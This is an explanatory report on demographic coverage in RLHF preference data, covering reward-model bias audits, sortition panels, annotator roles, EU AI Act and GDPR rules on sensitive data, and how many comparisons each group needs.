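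Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open-source reward models with opinion surveys. The models scored each possible reply to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched a group's actual replies, with 1 as a perfect match. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model, and the choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group did. On 493 questions from American surveys, covering 60 groups, the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and much less consistent for ethnicity (0.3).

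The best-matched people were Southerners with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models simply match the groups who label data best. The measure may partly explain this. A model that gives two replies equal scores counts as a 50–50 split, so it matches an evenly divided group perfectly but gets only 0.6 for a group that splits 90–10, even though its scores contain no information about either group.

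Other audits keep the content fixed and change the wording. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases where a reward model reverses its choice between two answers when the text is written in African American Language. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gives the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentions a white or male person. That is a clear bias, but it wouldn't change which answer the model prefers if every answer to the prompt got the same bonus.

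The same Skywork model had the best average pairwise accuracy in the main results of *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested whether 24 reward models follow a preference that the prompt makes clear. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and a prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers. The best model ranked the right answer first 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The styles were invented and aren't the preferences of social groups, so RMGAP can't measure a gap between groups. But it shows that a reward model can fail people who have said exactly what they want, and more data about their group may not fix that.

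### What causes a gap?

A reward model may agree less with a group because it was trained on too little of the group's data, because the group's members disagree among themselves, or because it kept a bias from the language model it started as. More comparisons would help with missing data but not with disagreement, and they might or might not outweigh an inherited bias.

Disagreement alone could produce gaps as large as many of those Li and colleagues found. If members of one community side with their own majority on 70% of comparisons, and members of another on 62%, a model that predicts both majorities perfectly still has a gap of 8 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of labellers around the world is responsible, but their audit can't distinguish this from disagreement. The base model can't fully explain the gaps, because RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b share a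 base model but differ in their preference data, and their gaps by location are 8.1 and 5.1 points.

Elle's audit can't separate the three explanations. Groups rank similarly across the models, and *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found much the same pattern of scores across groups in most of eight reward models. Both findings point to a common cause, but it could be shared preference data or similar pretraining text.

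In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the base model's influence by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data. They then had the models score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. In one training run, the difference narrowed at first, then held steady from about a third of the way through.

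Christian and colleagues also varied the amount of data, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Those built on a third base model, Qwen, remained distinct even then. These figures concern preferences for words, so they aren't coverage targets for groups of people, but they make it doubtful that 1,000 comparisons from country C would displace whatever the base model has already learned about C.

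*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to isolating the effect of a group's own feedback. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then tuned seven language models with direct preference optimization on feedback from one group at a time. The groups being compared supplied equal numbers of ratings, and the base models were the same, so neither the amount of feedback nor the choice of model can explain a difference in the results. On emotional awareness, models tuned on feedback from liberal participants scored 5.0 points better than those tuned on feedback from conservative participants, and models tuned on feedback from White participants scored 4.7 points better than those tuned on feedback from Black participants. On toxicity,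 models tuned on feedback from women scored 3.4 points better than those tuned on feedback from men.

"Better" here means a higher score from GPT-4o-mini, which rated the answers. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings might suit Black users more and still get a lower score. The experiment therefore shows that feedback from different groups changes a model in different ways, but not how well the resulting model serves each group. It also didn't use a separate reward model.

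### How far do demographic labels predict preferences?

Ali and colleagues found that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and are probably changes in odds, not in average rating.) But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores would be much higher if people of the same gender, politics or ethnicity mostly gave the same ratings.

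Other datasets, taken together, also suggest that most variation in preferences lies within demographic groups, although none of their figures directly estimates how much demographics explain. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries. In each country, substantial numbers preferred traditional answers while others preferred secular ones. In PRISM's American sample, even the most popular model won at most 45% of the time when it was among the opening answers. Kirk and colleagues also found differences between individuals who had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

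A person's country can be easy to guess from their survey replies even if it explains little of the variation in each one, because many slight differences can add up to a reliable signal. Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from a person's replies which of five countries they came from 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to each of 41 unrelated questions. Someone who sees all 41 replies can guess the person's country correctly about 90% of the time, even though country explains only 4% of the variation in any single reply and knowing it allows a correct guess of that reply just 60% of the time.

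That 60% is the upper limit for a target set by country. However many comparisons come from a country, a model with no other information about its users will still give many of them answers they wouldn't have chosen.

Smaller groups might capture more of the variation, but they quickly leave little data for each group. PRISM has an average of 12 people per country, so splitting each country into four age bands would leave an average of three people per band. Wu and Bodhwani warn that such fine divisions make estimates less certain and encourage unsupported assumptions about a group's members.

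Developers still need demographic labels to notice when a model consistently serves some people worse. If a reward model agrees with one religious community five percentage points less often than with another, it gets one more comparison in every 20 wrong for that community, even if religion is a weak predictor of what any one member prefers.

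## Which groups and jurisdictions should have a target?

A group is a good candidate for a target if a model could consistently fail its members, even if they disagree with one another. The developer also has to be able to find members, because meeting a target means recruiting them.

Language and country are the easiest groups to work with, because a model can detect the language of a prompt and a developer usually knows which country a user connects from. But both are rough guides to what people want. Portuguese speakers in Brazil and Mozambique, for example, live under different laws, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable proxies for culture. Age, religion, ethnicity and disability cut across languages and borders, but a developer can learn them only by asking people or guessing.

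An algorithm can also identify groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does by sorting people according to their recorded choices. The resulting clusters can capture disagreements that match no demographic label. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a cluster can predict choices well without matching any community, or even a stable set of values. They suggest checking whether the same clusters reappear in resampled data, help predict answers to new questions, and add anything to simple descriptors or a few earlier answers.

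Even a stable cluster is awkward to set a target for. A developer can't advertise for members of cluster 3, and people who don't know they belong to it can't object to how the model treats them. A small religious community whose members fall into several clusters would not show up in the results. Clustering is more useful as a check on groups the developer has already defined. If it keeps dividing people in country C into two groups with opposite preferences, C probably needs two targets.

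### How overlaps multiply

Everyone belongs to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as being over 60 or living in a rural area, give 20 groups if the developer counts each attribute separately. If every combination is its own group, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Estimating how often people prefer the shorter of two answers took at least 62 people per group, so covering every combination would take at least 63,488 people. There are options between using single attributes and using every combination. The figures in the table hold if each attribute splits the population in half, independently of the others.

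| Attributes that define each group | Number of groups | People needed for 62 in every group |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 124 |
| Two | 180 | 248 |
| Three | 960 | 496 |
| All ten | 1,024 | 63,488 |

There are almost as many three-attribute groups as full cells, but covering them takes 1/128 as many people because each person counts towards 120 of them. The number of people needed depends much more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups. Real attributes are often unevenly distributed, which makes the smallest groups smaller and raises the number needed. Finding 62 people with a trait that 2% of the population has takes a random sample of about 3,100, and finding 62 with two such traits takes about 155,000 if the traits are independent. These figures allow each group a 5% risk of missing the tolerance, so a guarantee that holds for all the overlapping groups at once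 takes more people.

Targets for single attributes can still miss problems in groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a reward model is wrong 10% of the time for younger women and older men, and 30% of the time for older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, its error rate is 20% for women, men, older people and younger people, so an audit by gender alone or age alone would find no gap.

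A reasonable compromise is to set targets for single attributes, then add a combination of attributes when a pilot study or complaints from people who share it suggest a distinct problem. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each cell and comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions before relying on the finer ones. They also note that overlapping groups can't simply be added up to represent a population. A 70-year-old woman who speaks Tamil would count three times in an average that weighted women, older people and Tamil speakers by their shares.

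### Proportional, equal or a minimum floor?

Suppose a developer can recruit 1,000 people to judge 20 pairs of answers each, and 94% of the assistant's users live in country A, 5% in B and 1% in C. The table compares three ways to divide the 1,000 places among the countries. Margins of error are at the 95% level, in percentage points, for the question about shorter answers.

| Standard | Country A | Country B | Country C |
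|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to users | 940 people, ±1.4 | 50 people, ±6.2 | 10 people, ±13.9 |
| Equal for all | 334 people, ±2.4 | 333 people, ±2.4 | 333 people, ±2.4 |
| Floor of 78, remainder to A | 844 people, ±1.5 | 78 people, ±5.0 | 78 people, ±5.0 |

A coverage target based on a tolerated error sets a minimum number of participants, because the margin of error for C depends on how many people in C take part, not on C's share of users. In this example, meeting the minimum in B and C reduces A's precision by about a tenth of a point.

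Equal allocation gives B and C far more data than a tolerance of five points requires. It also depends on the choice of group boundaries. If the developer treats four regions of A as separate groups, A receives four of six equal shares instead of one of three. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same effect in systems that weight perspectives equally, where splitting one perspective in two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. A floor has a milder form of this weakness, since splitting C into two language groups raises its minimum from 78 to 156. Under proportional allocation, a group's total share stays the same when it splits.

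Proportional allocation also keeps each group's influence on a pooled reward model in line with its size. A developer can get the same result by collecting enough data to meet the floor and then weighting it by population. Each person in C would have a weight of about 0.13 and each person in A about 1.11. These mild weights reduce precision only slightly, unlike the weight of 50 needed for C's comparisons in the earlier example.

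### What are the annotators for?

The right standard also depends on why the developer is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. Annotators in the extension role apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. Those in the evidence role help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Those in the authority role form a representative group whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when the developer disagrees. Coyne matches these roles to kinds of question, and the last column of the table applies the scheme to coverage targets.

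| Role | Coyne's example | Who should judge | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | None by group |
| Evidence about facts | Is its advice on a medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Enough experts, plus a floor for groups that may notice harms others miss |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A sample of the community | Proportional for one overall answer, a floor for separate answers by group |
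| Authority | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative panel | Proportional, perhaps with a minimum for small groups |

Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced under extension, because the designers want annotators who resemble them. For evidence about harm, Coyne draws on the philosophical view that people in a particular social position can often anticipate harms that outsiders can't. This calls for a wide range of annotators, whatever their shares of the population. Under authority, the annotators' claim to decide rests mainly on representation, since nobody elected them.

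A single assistant may therefore need several targets for the same group. For Country C, it might need no annotators for questions about tone, a few pharmacists who know the medicines sold there, 78 residents for questions about offensiveness, and some seats on a panel about political topics.

Confusing the roles can make a target meaningless. The InstructGPT team screened prospective contractors for agreement with the researchers' judgments, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Coyne classifies the project as extension, and the filter suits that role. But suppose a developer recruits 78 people to represent country C, applies the same filter, and recruits more until 78 have passed. The group will then consist of the residents of C who think most like the designers. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat.

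The scheme depends on someone deciding whether a question has an answer independent of people's opinions, and people disagree about that too. Coyne's election example has a factual answer but still goes to a panel, on the grounds that refusing to give that answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Whoever assigns questions to roles still has much power over the outcome.

### A quota system in practice

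Sortition, the selection of representatives by lottery, is one way to form a representative panel. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied a sortition method from citizens' assemblies to PRISM. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a relative 10% of its share of the population. With 145 seats, a category that makes up 20% of the population gets between 27 and 31, and one that makes up 2% gets three. The answers "Other" and "Prefer not to say" had no quota. Among the 1,394 people with usable preference data, 145 was the largest panel that could meet all the quotas.

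Many different panels could meet the quotas, so an algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns each possible panel a probability. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. People with the same answers on the quota attributes get the same chance of selection.

Sana and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization on four versions of the data. The first contained only the comparisons of a single panel drawn by the lottery. The second contained everyone's comparisons, weighted by each person's chance of selection, which matches the panel's training objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. The third was the full dataset without weights, and the fourth was PRISM's own US-representative sample. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions about 75 principles, which about 1,000 American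 adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's US-representative sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model did so 52.0% of the time. Smaller Llama models ranked in the same order. Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to demographic representation, but the number of passes over the data could also have contributed. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller datasets made more passes, and the ranking broadly follows the number of passes. When the researchers retrained the top two models for fewer steps,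 the models' leads narrowed but did not disappear. Even then, these two made about 12 and 7 passes, against 2 for the others.

The panel's large lead over the weighted version is also puzzling, because the two have the same objective on average. The researchers trained on only one panel, and their confidence intervals don't reflect how much the results could vary with a different one. Training a model on 145 people picked at random would have tested the quotas more directly.

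Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to the American part of PRISM, and 27 belonged to the British part. Sana and colleagues accepted this as a compromise because restricting the panel to Americans would have left a smaller pool. The quotas also apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could meet them without including any older Black women. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get three panel members, far fewer than the 62 needed to answer even one question about it. The quotas give such a group influence in proportion to its size, but a developer can't use them to measure how well the model serves its members.

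### Whom does the number represent?

A panel can match American demographic percentages while including people those percentages don't describe, such as a 50-year-old from Manchester. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in model-written text. The researchers asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of current American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and would make up 50% if women and men were represented equally.

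Zheng and colleagues argue that the right comparison can't be determined from the data. Someone has to state what the target is for, name the public whose representation matters and defend that choice, choose a rule for dividing weight among its members, and decide which statistics and categories to use. They choose residents for their own purpose. The make-up of a profession reflects past barriers and discrimination, so it isn't a standard to aim for just because its members have been counted accurately.

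A similar argument applies to an assistant's users. Suppose half the adults in country C are over 45 but only a tenth of the users are, because the assistant serves older people badly. A target proportional to current users would keep older people's share of the data at a tenth. If the developer wants to know whom the assistant serves badly, all adults would be a better reference population. Current users might be the right one for a tool that a company provides only to its own staff.

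The choice of target shares made a large difference in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which compared 51,840 generated characters with population shares for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Comparing the same characters with equal shares instead changed the mismatch score (from 0 to 1) for a given role and country by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model.

They add that setting a minimum also requires deciding which groups it covers, how high it is and who gets the remainder. Coverage targets have an advantage over quotas for fictional characters here, because the developer can derive the minimum from a tolerated error. The developer still has to justify that error and the list of groups.

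### What residents want and what the law requires

A coverage target can apply to the preferences of a jurisdiction's residents, but not to its law. In Coyne's terms, what the law permits is usually a question of fact, and lawyers are the people to ask. Residents' opinions matter where a legal test refers to community standards, but the law determines how they count.

If a developer treats legality as one more preference, other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose 88% of annotators choose a lawful answer over an unlawful one, which corresponds to a difference of 2 in reward. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and β is 1, the tuned policy still gives the unlawful answer 12% of the time. A smaller β lowers that share, but raises it if most annotators prefer the unlawful answer. This matters because some laws exist to protect a minority from what the majority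 would choose. A law can also change overnight, while comparisons that reflect the old rule stay in the dataset.

A developer can instead restrict the choice of policy:

maximise average reward − β × divergence, among policies that give unlawful answers a probability of at most δ

with δ as close to zero as the developer can enforce. Residents' preferences then decide only among lawful answers. If none of the remaining policies is acceptable, the developer may have to withhold the service from that jurisdiction.

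### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains duties that resemble a coverage target, but they apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems for recruitment and education. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk merely because many people use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as the law firm A&O Shearman had predicted during the negotiations.

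The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* (2026) requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It must also reflect the geographical setting as far as the purpose requires. Providers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. The data governance rules explicitly cover annotation and labelling.

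None of this sets a required number of comparisons or people. Article 10 leaves unclear what "representative" means for preference data. For a recruitment assistant, it could mean that annotators should judge answers about a wide range of applicants, or that the annotators should themselves be drawn from a wide range of applicants. A provider can meet the requirements with a combination of datasets, so a narrow set of preference comparisons might be acceptable if the provider's other data is broader.

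Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system's instructions to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. It does not require the instructions to state how much data the performance figures are based on, so a provider could report 71% accuracy for country C without revealing that the figure comes from ten people.

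The UK and China don't appear to set a number either. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that equality law and data protection law impose separate duties and that complying with one doesn't guarantee complying with the other. Article 8 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services requires providers to write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work for accuracy. This is close to Coyne's extension role, in which annotators apply a standard that someone else has set. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age and other traits, including when they select training data.

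### Limits on recording people's groups

A developer can't count comparisons by religion without knowing the annotators' religions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of such information. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the GDPR's special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender, language and country are ordinary personal data, with fewer restrictions. The rules therefore make coverage harder to measure for religion and ethnicity, which both stood out in Li and colleagues' audit.

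The Omnibus replaced the Act's earlier provision on this subject, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* sets out, providers of high-risk systems may use special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonymisation.
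- The provider controls access strictly and documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The provider records why the processing was necessary.

A second paragraph extends the permission to other AI systems and models, which would include a general assistant. The extension covers only biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and it does not require anyone to look for them.

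Several of these conditions are hard to reconcile with coverage targets. A developer who deletes the group labels after one audit has to collect them again to audit the next model. The ban on sharing seems to rule out publishing a dataset like PRISM on this basis, and it could stop a labelling company from passing its annotators' religions to the developer. Explicit consent is a separate ground under the GDPR, and it is easier to get from paid annotators than from millions of users.

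Requiring consent to record people's group membership makes groups harder to count, because some people will decline. If a developer recruits 78 members of a persecuted community and half choose "Prefer not to say", the developer will count only 39. Those 39 may also differ from the rest, for instance by being less afraid to speak.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far the permission should go. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) treats the old Article 10(5) as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. A European Parliament research note on the same provision (EPRS, 2025) takes the view that the GDPR prevails where the two conflict. However, the Act's *Recital 70* treats detecting and correcting bias as a matter of substantial public interest, a ground the GDPR recognises. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked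 lawmakers to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the words "strictly necessary".

EDF (2026), a briefing from the European Disability Forum, goes further. It calls easier processing of sensitive data especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination, and argues instead for stronger duties on developers and users of AI systems. A leaked list of annotators' disabilities or religions could indeed do lasting harm. But a stronger duty to correct bias would still require a way to find out whom a system serves badly.

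As a partial answer, an independent body could hold the labels and give the developer only totals for each group. The Act's Recital 67, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows certified third parties to help with data governance, but it isn't obvious how this fits with Article 4a's ban on access by other parties. Totals can also reveal what individuals chose. If a group has three annotators and the developer reports that all three preferred the faith-based reply, anyone who knows who took part can tell what each of them chose. Withholding results for groups that small would protect the annotators, but it would hide the groups with the least coverage.

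## How many comparisons does a group need?

A developer needs comparisons from a group to train the reward model, and more comparisons to check how well it predicts the group's choices. The two sets should not overlap, because a model can fit the quirks of its training comparisons and then look more accurate than it is when checked against them. The two sets should also come from different people. If the same 50 residents of country C supply both, the check measures only how well the model predicts those 50 people's choices.

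Ordinary survey statistics give the number of comparisons needed for checking. The number needed for training depends on how quickly a model learns a group's preferences, and estimates from the available methods differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Checking a group's accuracy

Suppose the developer wants to know a reward model's accuracy for country C, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer that the person chose. With n independent comparisons from a random sample of the group, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

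1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

where a is the accuracy. The margin is widest when a is 0.5, so that value gives a safe number. A margin of 3 points then takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 1,070 comparisons. If the accuracy is around 70%, about 900 are enough.

Each 95% interval has a 5% risk of missing the true accuracy, so a developer who checks 20 groups should expect one interval to miss. To have 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once, the developer can allow each a risk of only 0.25%. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02 and the requirement to about 2,540 comparisons per group. The requirement grows slowly as more groups are added, reaching about 3,700 per group for 200 groups.

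The number of comparisons a group needs also depends on what the developer wants to find out. With 1,070 comparisons from each of two groups, the gap between their accuracies has a margin of error of 4.2 points. Measuring the gap within 3 points takes about 2,130 from each. A developer may instead want to show that a group's accuracy is above a minimum of 65%. If the true accuracy is 70%, about 550 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, but if it is 68%, about 1,540 are needed for the same chance. Similarly, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that small margins between chatbots were the main obstacle to detecting a difference in votes on Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers.

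### Many answers from one person

These figures assume independent comparisons, but further judgments from the same person add less than judgments from new people, as the example of the 12 people showed. The within-person correlation ρ measures how much one person's comparisons repeat each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If each person makes k comparisons, the number needed rises by a factor of

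1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Statisticians call this the design effect. With 20 comparisons per person and ρ = 0.1, it is 2.9, so the number of comparisons needed rises from 1,070 to about 3,100, collected from about 155 people. The number needed for the result to hold for 20 groups at once rises to about 7,400 comparisons from 370 people in each group.

| Comparisons per person | Design effect | Comparisons needed | People needed |
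|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 3,100 | 155 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 11,600 | 117 |

One person's comparisons are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, no matter how many they make. In this example that limit is 10, so the developer needs at least 107 people. The limit can be very low when a rater repeats the same judgment. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. People who judge different pairs should repeat themselves far less than these models did.

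The value of 0.1 is an assumption. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a framework for auditing annotators' working conditions, states that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who supply preference data, but that such correlations can be substantial in other surveys, including on attitudes and sensitive topics. The earlier question about shorter answers implied a correlation of 0.16, which would raise the number of people needed from 155 to about 216. If the model's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is only about 0.04, and 94 people would be enough. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no correlation in the Arena votes, but it looked at votes on the same prompt, not votes by the same person. A developer can estimate the within-person correlation from a pilot in which each person judges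 several pairs.

Correlation can also come from a shared employer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that annotators often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. If all the annotators for country C come from one vendor, the ceiling of 1/ρ applies to the whole dataset. A correlation of just 0.001 among all their comparisons would make them worth at most 1,000 independent ones, so that vendor could not reach the target of 1,070. Working conditions can also bias the average. If they shift the choices of 30% of annotators by 10 points in the same direction, the average moves by 3 points, which equals the margin of error, and hiring more people under the same conditions won't correct it.

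The developer's existing 1,000 comparisons from country C are worth about 345 independent ones if 50 people made 20 each and ρ is 0.1. If the developer used them all for checking, it could measure accuracy to within 5.3 points but would have none left for training. Cross-validation lets it use every comparison for both purposes, though never in the same run. The developer divides the 50 people into ten sets of five, trains on nine sets, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every set has served as the test.

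### How uncertain are a group's rewards?

For training, the most direct approach is to ask how far the rewards learned from a group's comparisons could be from the group's true rewards. Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answer this for a reward model that adds up d numerical features of an answer, each multiplied by a weight. In practice the features usually come from the last layer of a language model, and training finds the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues apply the result to each group separately. Leaving out a small stabilising term, the bound for a group with N_g comparisons is

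error in the group's rewards ≤ (C / γ) × √((d + log(1/r)) / N_g)

Here r is the accepted risk that the bound fails, C is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify, and γ shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens.

The proof compares the slope of the training loss at the true weights with its curvature around them. With unlimited data, the slope there would be zero. With N_g comparisons, it is random, with a size close to √(d / N_g). The curvature is at least γ in the directions that the data covers. Training stops where the slope is zero, and if the slope at the true weights is small enough relative to the curvature, that point must be close to the true weights.

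The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted difference between the two answers' rewards, taken over the pairs that the group has judged. The bound is therefore weak for pairs unlike those in the data. Suppose 990 of country C's 1,000 pairs differ only in length and 10 differ only in whether the reply appeals to faith. The bound allows the weight on faith to be wrong by about ten times as much as the weight on length, since √(990/10) is about 10. With no pairs about faith, any weight on faith would fit the data equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues note that a small group's error is controlled only in the few directions its data covers.

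The bound would make a poor target, though. Suppose the last layer has 4,096 features, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the unspecified constant C equals 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would then take about 10.6 million comparisons from the group. If rewards could be as large as 3, it would take about 200 million. Developers train useful reward models on far fewer comparisons, partly because a few directions in a pretrained language model's representation of answers matter much more than the rest. The bound covers any true weights within the allowed range, including ones that no real group has. It also treats every comparison as independent, which on its own would make the number too low when each person judges many pairs.

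The bound follows the square-root rule described earlier, and it can also guide the choice of policy. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a principle called pessimism, under which the developer picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward within the bound. Suppose the faith-based reply has an estimated reward of 1.0 for people in C, give or take 1.2, and the secular reply has 0.5, give or take 0.2. A pessimistic developer would choose the secular reply, because its worst case is 0.3, compared with −0.2 for the faith-based reply. This protects C from a bad guess, but a badly covered group tends to get whichever answers the developer already knows most about.

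### Reading the number off a learning curve

Rolf and colleagues start from measured errors instead. They assume that a group's error falls with the amount of data according to the formula

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. The second falls with data from anybody, and δ is a floor. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, the second term disappears. If groups make no difference to the task, the first one does. Most cases lie in between: a model may learn what makes an explanation clear from all users, and need people in C only to learn how formal they want it to be.

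Solving for n_g gives the target:

n_g = (σ² / (tolerated error − shared term − δ))^(1/p)

The table uses σ² = 2, p = 0.5, a shared term of 0.02 and a floor of 0.20. Error here is the share of comparisons the reward model gets wrong.

| Tolerated error | Left for the group's own term | Comparisons needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 625 |
| 0.26 | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 0.24 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
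| 0.23 | 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 0.22 | 0 | No number is enough |

The number of comparisons needed rises steeply near the limit. Reducing the error from 0.30 to 0.26 takes 1,875 more comparisons, while reducing it from 0.24 to 0.23 takes 30,000 more. The group can't reach an error of 0.22 by adding its own comparisons, because the shared term and the floor add up to that much. If more data from other groups lowered the shared term to 0.01, 40,000 comparisons from the group would achieve 0.22. But no amount of data from any group would bring the error down to 0.20, so a developer who had promised that would have to change something other than the number of comparisons.

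The exponent p matters more than any other number in the formula, because halving the group's own term takes 2^(1/p) times as much data. Rolf and colleagues fitted p separately for each group in their five datasets. It was 0.47 for images of animals and 0.54 for images of vehicles, so halving that term would take about four times as many images. For skin lesions, p was 0.20 in older patients (32 times as many images) and 0.13 in younger patients (about 200 times as many).

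For ratings of fantasy books, the fitted exponent was 0.02. Taken literally, that means halving the term would require about a million billion times as many reviews. A more sensible reading is that the fit can't distinguish a very slow decline from no decline. Between 2,500 and 50,000 reviews, the term falls only from 0.33 to 0.31, so it behaves almost like a second floor. This is also why the estimate of the actual floor was so uncertain.

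### How much can a pilot tell?

A developer who wants such a curve for country C could proceed as follows:

1. Collect a pilot of several hundred comparisons from C and set some of the people aside for testing.
2. Train reward models on random subsets of the remaining data, varying the number of comparisons from C and the total number separately.
3. Measure each model's error on the people set aside.
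4. Fit the curve to these errors and solve it for the tolerated error.

The last step is the least reliable because it usually requires extrapolating the curve far beyond the pilot. The next table compares the curve from the previous example with one that has a smaller exponent, a σ² of 1.17, and a combined floor and shared term of 0.126.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error with 100 comparisons | 0.420 | 0.420 |
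| Error with 200 comparisons | 0.361 | 0.365 |
| Error with 400 comparisons | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Comparisons needed for an error of 0.26 | 2,500 | About 1,370 |
| Comparisons needed for an error of 0.22 | No number is enough | About 4,480 |

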